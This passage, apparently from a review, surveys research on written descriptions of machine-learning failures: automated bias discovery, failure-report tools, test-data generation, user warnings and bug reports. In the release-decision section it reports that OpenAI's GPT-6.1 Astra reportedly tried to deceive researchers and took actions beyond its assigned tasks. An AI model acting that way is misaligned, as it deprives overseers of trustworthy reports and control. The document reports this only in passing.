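The failures seem to be real. On a second, separately collected set of ImageNet photos, the original classifier again did worse on the hard subset in 25 of the 31 classes. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers used the same photos to write the phrases and measure the gain. They had looked for phrases that matched the original classifier's errors, and almost any change to a classifier will fix a few errors chosen that way. Even if the measured gain is accurate, the retrained classifier still got more than 70% of the hard photos wrong.

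The researchers also tried phrases from Bias-to-Text, an automated method that Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. The method captions each misclassified image, extracts common keywords, and ranks them by how much more closely they match the misclassified images than the correctly classified ones. When the Clarify team retrained on the top keyword for each class, accuracy on the hard subsets fell from 45.2% to 44.3%. The "goat" keyword for bighorn sheep came from Bias-to-Text, and some of its other keywords matched almost no images. For example, "street lamp", the top keyword for "spotlight", matched only one.

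This is weaker evidence for human phrases than it first appears. Each set of phrases defined its own hard subsets, so the two classifiers were tested on different photos. The researchers also saw ten suggested keywords per class from a procedure modelled on Bias-to-Text, and part of their contribution was to reject bad suggestions.

### Leaving the person out

On the standard datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, automated phrases work about as well as true group labels. Kim and colleagues used several keywords per class, such as "forest" and "bamboo", had CLIP assign each training image to the nearest one, and ran Group DRO on the resulting groups. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 90.0% using true group labels. These two failures can therefore be named and repaired without anyone looking at the images. The scores don't show that automated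 keywords beat phrases written by people, because Kim and colleagues retrained different networks from the Clarify team.

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model for more of the work. The software collects sentences that fit the correctly classified images better than the misclassified ones, and the language model proposes features that the classifier may depend on. The software then uses similarity scores to label the images for each feature and retrains the classifier's last layer on balanced data. Accuracy reached 91.4% on the worst waterbird group and 88.9% on the worst CelebA group, slightly above Group DRO with true labels in the same comparison.

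Ghosh and colleagues also tested their automated repair on chest X-rays, where most of Clarify's participants could not have helped much. A classifier for collapsed lungs had learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition, so it did badly on patients who had not yet been treated. The repair raised its score on those patients from 60.3% to 76.2%, compared with 71.1% for Group DRO. The sentences here came from radiologists' reports. Replacing those reports with AI-generated descriptions made the X-ray results worse.

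## What developers do with written failure reports

Clarify retrains a model directly on a user's phrase. A developer who receives reports from many users first has to work out which reports describe the same problem and whether that problem is real.

### Turning 163 reports into hypotheses

*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* describes an experiment with an eyeglass detector that was right more than 99% of the time on its test photos. The researchers showed some of the detector's errors to workers on a crowdsourcing site and collected 163 written reports on the likely causes. One worker blamed rimless, reflective glasses. Reporting on three photos took about five minutes and paid a dollar.

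The researchers also built Deblinder, software that helps developers read such reports in bulk. It picks out key phrases and arranges them on a map, with similar phrases close together ("helmet" near "hat") and common ones in larger type. Clicking a phrase shows the reports that contain it. The developer groups reports that seem to describe the same problem and names it, for example "clear glasses".

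Deblinder offers two ways to test the idea. To check whether the detector is really weak on the named group, the developer can search the photo site Flickr for new photos that fit the group's name and see how often the detector fails on them. To check the suspected cause, the developer can edit a photo, perhaps by darkening a pair of clear frames, and see whether the detector now finds the glasses.

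Ten practitioners tried the software in sessions of up to an hour. Eight were doctoral students and two worked at software companies, and all had at least three years' experience with machine learning. Seven suspected thin, clear or missing rims, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected covered eyes. Eight got their ideas from the map, while the other two arrived with ideas and looked for them in the reports.

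The practitioners agreed more than Johnson and colleagues' students did, but they had an easier task. The students had to find a pattern in photos, whereas the practitioners read reports in which other people had already suggested what went wrong. The practitioners may have agreed only because the reports often mentioned rims.

### Why reports are not enough

The Deblinder researchers give two reasons why a collection of reports doesn't establish a failure. One is that people report only errors. Suppose 60 of the 163 reports, or 37%, mention clear glasses. If 37% of all the people photographed in glasses wore clear ones, the reports don't show that clear glasses cause more errors than other glasses. Johnson and colleagues suspected the same selection effect in groups of similar errors.

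The other reason is that users are guessing at the cause. The detector may have missed people with clear glasses because they all happened to wear them low on the face. New photos of clear glasses might not reveal this, but an edited photo could.

One of the ten practitioners did not realise at first that every report described an error, and another mistook the reports for other developers' hypotheses. The researchers don't consider this confusion a serious flaw, because developers who collect their own reports will know where they came from. That seems right for a small team, but less so for a company where the person who reads the reports didn't design the form.

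Three practitioners were also unsure how specific to be. One hesitated between "face is obstructed" and "hair is covering their face". The choice matters later because the broader name also requires photos of hats and scarves.

To find out whether the hypotheses were any use, the researchers searched the web for photos that matched the common ones and retrained the detector. They compared three training sets, each built on the same random selection of the original photos:

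- the selection plus 600 more of the original photos
- the selection plus 644 new web photos of people with and without glasses
- the selection plus 673 new web photos showing clear glasses or covered faces

The detector trained on the third set did best at almost every size of the original selection. The detector trained on the second set also did consistently better than the one trained on the first, so some of the benefit came from having photos from a new source. The advantage shrank as the selection grew towards 70,000 photos, which isn't surprising since fewer than 700 were added.

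This is fairly good evidence that the hypotheses pointed to useful data. It is weaker evidence that the written reports helped, because no developers worked from the misclassified photos alone. Because the researchers measured performance on the whole test set, their results also don't show how much the detector improved on clear glasses.

### What practitioners rely on by choice

Deblinder showed its users written reports. Written descriptions played a much smaller part in two Delft University of Technology studies of how practitioners look for faults in image classifiers.

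For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 organisations for about an hour each. They asked each practitioner to imagine taking over an intern's model, which recognised types of room for blind users, and to decide whether it was ready. The practitioners received the model's accuracy, some example photos and a confusion matrix, which shows how often the model mistakes each type of room for each of the others. The researchers had built faults into the scenario. For instance, the intern had trained the model on polished photos from the web, but blind users would take their own pictures at home.

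Most practitioners first checked the confusion matrix for frequent errors. They then looked through photos for anything the errors had in common, often with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. They mentioned almost none of the other debugging tools published by researchers, mainly because they hadn't heard of them.

Only three of the 18 practitioners tested their hypotheses before attempting a repair. One would hide everything in a photo except the suspected feature and see whether the model became more confident. Most of the others would make a change and see whether the model improved. This can work, but it is a slow way to rule out a wrong hypothesis, and a better score doesn't show that the hypothesis was right. Until the interviewer raised the subject, three quarters of the more experienced practitioners hadn't considered faults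 that the scores didn't reveal.

Some practitioners did want written descriptions of failures. One in effect asked for them by requesting software that would divide 25 misclassified images of dining rooms into groups, such as dining rooms with a kitchen in the background.

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues trained a model to recognise ten species of bird and planted several faults in it. For example, every training photo of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no other training photo did, so the model learned to identify the species by the cactus. Eighteen practitioners then searched for faults with an interface that showed saliency maps alongside written lists of the features the model seemed to use. Crowd workers had supplied the words by naming what the maps highlighted.

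On average, the practitioners found 3.5 faults for which they could also propose a suitable repair. All but one preferred the pictures to the text, because they could take in several at a glance. But the text helped practitioners who knew little about birds work out which part of the bird a saliency map was highlighting. Five practitioners also used the text lists for the whole model, and quickly noticed that "cactus" and "water" were odd things for a bird classifier to rely on. To notice this from the maps, they would have had to open many photos and remember what they saw.

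Both the saliency maps and the written lists also misled people. Some practitioners settled on a wrong explanation after seeing a few saliency maps and proposed a fix based on it. One decided that the model was biased towards colour in general, found photos of several species that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking. The lists misled people when an interesting feature appeared in very few photos.

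These results are better evidence of habits and preferences than of usefulness. Participants in the 2022 study all had both the words and the pictures, and none of them carried out a repair. The two papers may also overlap, because the 2022 project began with 18 interviews about a similar room-recognition task.

### Collecting images that fit a description

If practitioners rarely test their hypotheses, software could do it for them. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) presents a tool that finds groups of images on which a model performs poorly, describes them and selects new training images to match. Unlike Domino, which groups the errors first and then looks for a name for each group, HiBug2 starts with the names, so every group it finds already has one.

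A language model that can read images first proposes attributes that might matter, such as a person's pose, background clutter or image sharpness. It lists possible tags for each attribute ("sitting" or "lying down" for pose) and then tags every image in the dataset. This takes about half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 requests running at once.

The software next looks for combinations of tags on which the tested model does badly. There are usually too many to try them all, so the software skips combinations that fit fewer than ten images. Adding a tag never increases the number of images that fit, so if "white, sitting" fits fewer than ten, the software can also skip every longer combination that includes both tags. It can't rule out longer combinations this way using accuracy, which can rise or fall with each added tag. For combinations of four tags, the search was about 510 times faster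 than trying them all.

Chen and colleagues count a combination of tags as weak if the model scores more than 20 points below its overall performance, the same gap Johnson and colleagues used. In a classifier for five kinds of bear, they found 1,086 weak combinations of three tags. One was white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the classifier tended to confuse with polar bears.

No developer is likely to read 1,086 descriptions, and some of them are probably noise. A classifier that is right 78% of the time will get five or fewer out of ten images right about 5% of the time by chance, so a search through thousands of small groups should find many such cases. False descriptions matter less if developers only use them to choose data, since each one wastes a few images, but they would matter a great deal in a report to a manager.

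To repair the model, HiBug2 tags a separate pool of images and picks those that fit the weakest tag combinations. Chen and colleagues compared this with random selection and with HiBug, an earlier version whose tags were less consistent and mostly described the main object. For each task, all three methods added the same number of images (about 500 for classification, 1,240 for pose estimation and 500 for object detection). The scores are accuracy for classification and average precision for the other two tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

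| Task | Before repair | Random images | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Estimating people's poses | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

In the bear task, random images account for 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained, so a developer who didn't compare against them would greatly overestimate how much the descriptions helped. In object detection, random images added less than half a point, while HiBug2 added more than three. Choosing images by description seems to help most when more of the usual data would barely improve the model.

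The comparison leaves out methods that select examples without using words, such as Jain and colleagues' method, which ranks examples by their similarity to past errors. Both HiBug tools use tags, so the table shows that selecting with better tags outperforms selecting with worse ones, and that either outperforms random selection.

Unlike the failing images, written descriptions can help predict weaknesses that the original data never showed. HiBug2 does this by taking a combination of tags on which a model performs poorly and swapping one tag for a similar one. Performance on the predicted combinations was 7.6% below the overall level for classification, 34.5% below for pose estimation and 64.6% below for object detection. A developer could look for images of these cases before any user ran into them.

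### Side effects of fixing one group

Chen and colleagues also tested how repairing one weakness affected the others. They trained the bear classifier further on just 20 new photos, all of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy on that group rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. In weak groups that shared one of the two tags, such as white bears in other poses, it rose from 84.0% to 86.2%. In groups that shared neither tag, it fell from 82.9% to 79.1%.

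The gain on overlapping groups suggests that several descriptions can refer to one underlying fault, so a developer who receives 1,086 descriptions doesn't need a separate repair for each. But the loss on other photos could easily outweigh this gain. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 photos fit the description, 300 share one of its two tags and 680 share neither. At those rates, the repair would fix about 14 photos and spoil about 26.

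Chen and colleagues think the classifier adapted too closely to the 20 photos. This is plausible because the larger repairs improved overall scores. The experiment did not compare the results with training on 20 random photos, so some of the gain on overlapping groups may have come from extra training on teddy bears of any kind.

### Writing practice questions for a language model

A written description of a language model's failures has a more direct role when a developer uses another model to write the training data, because that model can work from the description. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written profile of a model's weaknesses leads to better practice questions.

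EvalTree starts with a benchmark, a set of test questions on which the model being tested already has scores. A language model writes down the skill each question requires, leaving out the question's details. The software groups similar skills into broader ones and repeats this until it has a tree with one overall skill at the top. A language model then describes each branch. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, for example, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions on combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometry.

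The software then works down the tree, testing whether accuracy on each branch is significantly below a threshold the developer sets. It adds a branch to the profile only if all the sufficiently large branches directly below it are also weak. Otherwise, a model that struggles only with abstract algebra might be described as "weak at algebra", and the developer would give it training it doesn't need.

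For the repair, Zeng and colleagues had a language model write new questions and answers. Each request included one random weakness from the profile and five random example questions from the benchmark. A comparison group used a generic description of what the benchmark tests instead of a weakness. Two other groups used profiles from earlier methods, in one of which a language model describes how failed questions differ from solved ones. Every group produced the same number of questions.

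The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, on the maths questions. They trained DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small programming model, on questions about data-science code. EvalTree's profile led to the highest accuracy on both. On MATH, it raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as the generic description did.

This is one of the cleaner tests of a failure description because the five examples came from the whole benchmark, not just from the failures, so the question writer could learn where the model was weak only from the description. The poorer results with the other two profiles also suggest that the quality of the description matters.

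Zeng and colleagues included a group trained on real questions from the benchmark, and EvalTree's questions did slightly better. They warn that the comparison isn't fair, since the real questions came from the same source as the test and so had an advantage. The real questions also included some the model could already answer, so the comparison doesn't test raw failures. The researchers could easily have given the question writer five questions that the model failed, with no description, and asked for more like them, but they didn't. The experiment shows that a specific description works better than a vague one, but not whether failing examples would work as well.

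Another EvalTree finding shows how a profile could mislead a developer. Zeng and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models. Under a description about inclusive and ethical communication, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. Many of the requests under that description were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. People had to look at the requests to see that the fault was in the voting. A program that automatically wrote training data to correct the low ranking could have taught GPT-4 to comply with toxic requests.

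### Deciding whether to release a model

A description of a failure can also lead a developer to delay a model's release. In the 2023 interviews, Balayn and colleagues asked practitioners how they would know that the room-recognition model was ready, and they did not agree on a standard. One wanted accuracy above 95% because blind people's safety was at stake, while others would have compared the model with existing ones or with how often people agree with each other about the same photos. Some would have left the decision to whoever had ordered the model. Another practitioner said he would stop looking at saliency maps once a model reached 99.9%.

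Understanding a failure sometimes made practitioners more lenient. One said that if he understood why the model had labelled a kitchen as a dining room, he would no longer count the label as an error. The explanation doesn't help a blind user standing in the kitchen, though the leniency may be reasonable when the photo is ambiguous. Balayn and colleagues note that such leniency is questionable when the stakes are high.

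In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dropped its plan to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed the model fell short on safety. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that traced the decision to problems found in internal testing. The model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

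These accounts show that the decision followed tests and what kinds of behaviour were involved, but not whether the people who decided relied mainly on scores, transcripts of the model's behaviour or written findings, or whether they would have decided differently without one of these.

Neither Delft study isolates the effect of a written description on a release decision. In the 2023 interviews, every practitioner received the same scores and photos but no written findings. The experiments with Deblinder, HiBug2 and EvalTree measured retrained models but included no release decisions. Researchers could isolate the effect by giving several teams the same scores and transcripts for a model with known faults, adding a written summary for half of the teams, and comparing how many in each group decide to launch.

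## Telling users where an AI is unreliable

A company that releases a model despite a known weakness can still warn users. This is easier than retraining the model, which may need data the company doesn't have. But users can't change the model, so they benefit only if they recognise the cases the warning covers and handle them better than the AI would.

Cabrera and colleagues tested such warnings on 225 people they recruited online. Each person either judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, sorted satellite photos into ten types of scene, or sorted photos of birds into ten species. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers plus descriptions of where the AI was weak. The researchers then excluded 16 of the 225 for failing an attention check or scoring below 10%.

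### When overruling the AI pays

The researchers simulated the AI and set which of its answers were right and wrong, so that everyone who worked with it saw the same error rate. Each participant judged 30 items in random order.

| Items | AI correct | Reviews | Satellite photos | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 (95%) | From the whole dataset | From the whole dataset | From the whole dataset |
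| 5 | 2 (40%) | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
| 5 | 1 (20%) | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

Participants who received descriptions saw one beside each of the ten items from the weak groups, so they didn't have to remember a warning or work out whether it applied. Each description gave either the AI's accuracy on that type of item or how often the AI confused the two classes.

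Someone who always followed the AI would get 19 + 2 + 1 = 22 of the 30 items right, or 73.3%. Now suppose a user follows the AI on the 20 ordinary items, ignores it on the other ten, and gets a fraction p of those ten right. The expected score is

19 + 10p

which exceeds 22 only if p is above 0.3. A user who recognises the birds 80% of the time would score 27. A user who picks one of the ten species at random would score 20, two fewer than by following the AI blindly. The break-even point also differs between the weak groups. A user who is right 30% of the time should follow the AI on wrens, where it is right 40% of the time, and overrule it on woodpeckers, where it is right 20% of the time.

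The review task should have been easier because it had only two possible answers. A user with no skill at spotting fakes could reverse the AI's answer on every flagged review, get seven of the ten right and score 26 overall. Yet the descriptions did not raise accuracy on the flagged reviews, perhaps because they gave a percentage and users had to work out for themselves that they should reverse the answer. Telling users to choose the opposite answer might have worked better, but nobody tested that.

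### What the descriptions added

Results differed by task. In the review task, people with the AI and the descriptions were about 14 points more accurate than people working alone, but all three groups did worse than someone who always followed the AI. In the satellite task, the three groups did about equally well. People working alone already got about 90% right, so a much weaker AI could do little to improve their accuracy. In the bird task, people with the AI and the descriptions did better than the AI alone. They also beat people working alone by about 8 points, a barely significant difference (p = 0.048).

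These comparisons combine the benefit of the AI with the benefit of the descriptions. The fairer comparison is between people who had the AI with descriptions and people who had it without them. The overall difference between these two groups was not significant in any task. With about 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The accuracy figures for each group of items suggest that the descriptions may have helped in two ways. One is by helping people catch the errors that the descriptions named, though this happened clearly in only one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. People who had the AI without descriptions did worse on woodpeckers than people working alone, so the AI was misleading them about a distinction they could make for themselves. People who also had the descriptions avoided most of that drop in accuracy.

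The descriptions may also have led people to rely more on the AI where it was strong. On the 20 ordinary reviews, people with the AI and descriptions were about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, while people with only the AI were about 13 points more accurate. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its errors fall into predictable groups. This is plausible, but they reported no significant difference between the two AI groups on these reviews.

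If the effect is real, it could also be dangerous. Users who trust the AI more outside the listed weaknesses will also trust it more on any weakness the list omits. The experiment couldn't show this, because the descriptions covered every weak group.

The researchers also told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was 73.3% accurate on the 30 items. They argue that this shouldn't affect the comparison, since everyone with the AI heard the same figure. But the descriptions partly corrected that figure, and only some participants received them. If participants had heard the true figure, they might have been more careful even without descriptions.

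The mismatch also makes the warnings look more valuable than they would usually be. If an AI had these weak groups and really was 90% accurate overall, the weak groups would make up about 8% of its cases instead of a third. A user who gets 80% of the weak cases right would then gain about 4 percentage points of accuracy by overruling the AI on them, compared with about 17 in the experiment.

People needed some practice to use the descriptions. In the review task, people with descriptions started out no more accurate than people with only the AI, but improved by about 0.6 points per item. Some participants noticed patterns without help. One who had no descriptions wrote that the AI usually got the main type of bird right but could get the subtype wrong, which covers both weak groups. No group studied a set of the AI's mistakes instead of the descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether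 raw examples would have worked as well.

### Finding cases where people misjudge the AI

In practice, somebody has to find the weak groups, and a warning may not appear when the user needs it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search and used a short course on working with the AI (onboarding) to teach people the results before they started work. In the main task, participants had to say whether a blurred photo taken from a car contained a traffic light, with help from a real object detector.

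Their software looks for groups of photos in which people make poor decisions about when to use the AI, whereas Domino looks for the AI's errors. A weakness that everyone already notices doesn't need to be taught. The software can also find cases where people trust the AI too little, so some of the resulting lessons are to use the AI more.

To collect the data, the researchers had 25 people judge photos with and without the AI, and recorded when they chose to use its answer. The software represents each photo as a list of numbers, e, and the AI's output as a, then looks for regions of similar cases. A case belongs to a region if

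‖w ∘ ((e, a) − c)‖ < γ

where c is the centre of the region, γ is its radius, and w sets how much each number counts towards the distance. Each region comes with one piece of advice, either to use the AI or to ignore it. The software adjusts the region to increase the gain, which is

errors people make with their present habits − errors they would make by following the advice

Suppose a region contains 100 photos of empty highways at night. People currently get 78 right, but they would get 90 right if they always used the AI. Their mistakes would fall from 22 to 10, so the gain is 12. A region must also be neither too small nor too large, and most of its photos must call for the same advice. The software adds one region at a time, and it found ten for the traffic-light study.

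To describe each region, a language model then receives captions of 15 random photos from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a sentence that should tell the two groups apart. The software next finds the outside photo that best matches the sentence and the inside photo that matches it least. It adds their captions to the lists as counterexamples and asks the model for a new sentence.

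Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of night-time highways with no cars. The language model's first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not the lack of cars, because the captions it was given mentioned cars only when they were present. The search then found a city street at night with many cars, which was outside the region. After two rounds of counterexamples, the description specified an "uncongested" highway.

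In a separate test, the researchers gave the software groups of photos that each contained a particular object, and scored how closely its description matched the object's name. The average score was 65.1 when the language model saw only photos from inside the group, 67.0 when it also saw photos from outside, and 68.0 after ten rounds of counterexamples. Each figure had a standard error of about 3, so the improvement could be due to chance. The counterexamples also test only whether a sentence separates the region from other photos, not whether the advice is right for every new photo that fits the sentence.

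### What the traffic-light lessons taught

Each lesson covered one region. The participant judged a photo with the AI's help, then learned whether their own answer and the AI's were correct. They then saw the description of the region, the advice, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and a gallery of photos from it. Participants later repeated any lesson whose photo they had judged wrongly.

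One comparison group had shorter lessons with only the practice photo and feedback. Another had no lessons but saw the relevant description and advice on the screen during the task. The researchers recruited 50 people for each version of the traffic-light study. They also ran a version in which people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

| Help during or before the task | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
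|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| AI, full lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| AI, practice and feedback without descriptions | 80.4% | – |
| AI, written recommendations during the task | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| AI, full lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The traffic-light detector alone was right 79.0% of the time. People using it without lessons did slightly worse. The full lessons raised their accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). With these lessons, people also used the detector's answer more often, on 25.5% of photos instead of 16.5%, and took about two seconds less per photo.

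The improvement from 77.2% to 82.6% is real, but it doesn't show that the descriptions caused it. The group that had only practice and feedback got more than half of that improvement, reaching 80.4%. The remaining difference of 2.2 points has a standard error of about 1.9, so it may be chance. Mozannar and colleagues point out that only the full lessons significantly beat no lessons, but this doesn't mean that the full lessons significantly beat the shorter ones.

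The shorter lessons also used different regions. These came from Domino, so participants practised on cases chosen for the AI's errors rather than for people's poor use of the AI. They also didn't get the advice, the accuracy figures or the gallery. Any of these could explain the difference between the groups. To isolate the effect of the descriptions, the researchers would have had to give both groups the same regions, photos and feedback, and remove only the descriptions from one group's lessons.

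With only written recommendations, people were 81.4% accurate, which was not significantly better than with no lessons. Adding recommendations after the full lessons didn't help either. People then used the AI's answer on 66.5% of photos, but were less accurate than with the lessons alone.

Even the people without lessons received some failure descriptions, because everyone began by reading a card that listed the AI's accuracy on several types of photo, such as 62% on photos with one to four traffic lights. That figure probably made little difference, since anyone who could count the traffic lights in a photo wouldn't need the AI's help to tell whether there was one. The card's figures for photos without cars, photos taken in daytime or overcast weather, and photos with few pedestrians probably didn't help much either, because they ranged from 75% to 83%, close to the AI's stated average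 of 78%.

### Why the exam lessons did not raise accuracy

The researchers took exam questions from 14 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The lessons had no measurable effect on accuracy. Recommendations without lessons added about six seconds per question and seemed to make people less accurate, although this loss was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. People were much weaker than the AI, and the AI often expressed uncertainty in its one-sentence explanations, so people already had a warning.

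The first explanation follows from the same arithmetic as in the bird task. People working alone got 52.8% of the questions right, so a typical participant gains by overruling the AI only on subjects where it is right less often than that. Even on one of its weak subjects, the AI can still be right more often than a typical participant. Suppose the AI gets 60% of statistics questions right and the user gets 50%. A warning that the AI is poor at statistics is true, but a user who responds by ignoring the AI's answers will do worse.

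Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons. They measured a weak group by its coverage, which is the share of all the AI's errors that fall in the group, and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5. In a group at that threshold, the AI is still right two thirds of the time, well above what the average participant managed alone.

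The exam data did contain such groups, so there were real weaknesses to describe, but the descriptions may have been poor. Stringham and colleagues used a language model to score how well several methods recovered known weak groups, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method from the onboarding study never averaged above 3.25. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better. On the exam's maths subjects, this approach scored 4.47, compared with 2.40 for the onboarding method.

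They also measured success differently, by whether people got better at predicting when the AI would fail. Twenty people looked at 20 exam questions and said whether they would use the AI for each one, then read the descriptions from the earlier study and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people improved, and the average improvement was large (p = 0.0009).

This suggests that people can learn something from written descriptions even when their exam scores don't improve. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions caused the learning, because there was no control group and everyone judged the same questions twice. Most of the participants were doctoral students in language processing or their friends. The researchers had first tried recruiting online, but in a pilot with rewritten instructions, they trusted only two of six people to have understood the task.

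The results by subject also show how a description can mislead people. Their accuracy at predicting the AI's failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think people matched questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. Participants in the bird study avoided this problem because the right description appeared beside each item. Someone who reads a list of weaknesses days before using the AI has to match them to questions from memory.

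Predicting that an AI will fail helps a user only if they can get the answer another way. Outside an experiment, a user who distrusts an answer can look it up or ask a colleague. Users' accuracy on an exam without such help may therefore understate the value of a warning. Measuring only whether people would use the AI doesn't show whether they end up with a better answer.

Warnings may cover a smaller share of a stronger model's errors. On a set of school maths problems sorted by the skill they required, GPT-3.5 had five weak groups that met the threshold, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The later GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user would have less to remember, but most of the errors would fall outside the warning. Both models are now old, and a company would have to recheck its list with every new release.

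### General warnings on chatbots

Chatbots answer questions on almost any subject, so their makers often give a general warning instead of listing the kinds of questions the chatbot tends to get wrong. Users don't have to work out whether a general warning applies to their question, but it doesn't help them tell good answers from bad ones, and it can easily make them more suspicious of both.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people. Participants answered two hard reasoning questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be good or bad, and could then revise their answer. For some participants, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the AI might lack information about their situation.

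On the reasoning questions, the reminder seemed to make people more selective about which advice they followed. When the advice was right and differed from their own answer, people switched to it 71% of the time with the reminder and 66% without it. When the advice was wrong, they switched 44% of the time with the reminder and 56% without it. The ratio of the first rate to the second was 1.62 with the reminder and 1.17 without it (p = 0.04).

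The result calls for caution because it was the only significant improvement among twelve comparisons of this ratio. The comparisons covered three kinds of intervention, each tested on the reasoning questions and on three ways of scoring the bean estimates. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio on the bean estimates, and final accuracy didn't differ significantly on either task. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a reminder that appears with every answer.

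A longer warning had a worse result in Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned Estonian high school students to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, four of which were wrong.

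Reading about the limitations seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. They rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group (p = 0.025). They accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall, they made the right choice on about 4.6 of the eight puzzles, compared with about 5.0 in the other group.

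The analysis included only 36 students, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The researchers also excluded five people who had read the longer text in under 30 seconds, which could have made the two groups less comparable. Students who read the longer text didn't report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the others, so they may not have absorbed its message. Puppart and Aru contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers after reading a short text about a more specific weakness, an AI's poorer performance on unfamiliar data.

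Longer teaching with practice looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Some attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they also practised judging answers and rewriting requests. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers supplied a suggested request for each problem, and half of these requests left out important information.

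Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete requests, compared with 66.7% for pupils who hadn't. When they used an incomplete request, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They accepted complete requests almost as often as the others did (74.4% and 79.2%), so they had not just become suspicious of all requests. Their final scores were also modestly higher.

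The school assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. In addition, 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop also combined explanations of how models fail with guided practice, and no group received only one of them. In the traffic-light study, practice and feedback without descriptions produced more than half of the apparent gain, so practice may account for much of the workshop's effect too.

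## Written explanations of software faults

Unlike the users of an AI, programmers can change the system that fails. They were also describing faults to one another in writing long before machine learning was common, so software engineering researchers have had more time to compare such descriptions with raw evidence. In one experiment, they counted the faults that people fixed.

### What developers want in a bug report

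For *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2008), Bettenburg, Just and colleagues surveyed three large open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. They received responses from 156 experienced developers and 310 people who often reported bugs, and kept the consistent ones, 130 from developers and 215 from reporters. Developers ticked which of 16 kinds of information they had used to fix bugs, then chose at most three that had helped most. Reporters ticked which kinds they had supplied, then chose at most three that were hardest to provide. Each percentage below is a share of the people who had used or supplied that item.

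| Part of the report | Developers who ranked it among the most helpful | Reporters who ranked it among the hardest to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce the fault | 83% | 51% |
| Stack trace (the chain of functions running at a crash) | 57% | 24% |
| Test case (a short program that triggers the fault) | 51% | 75% |
| What happened | 33% | 2% |
| What should have happened | 22% | 3% |
| Summary | 13% | 4% |

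Bug reporters found it easy to write a summary or say what went wrong, but developers got much more help from items that took more effort. Unlike a failure description, written steps to reproduce tell the developer how to make the failure happen again, so anyone who follows them gets a raw example. Developers named mistakes in these steps as the most serious problem, closely followed by missing information.

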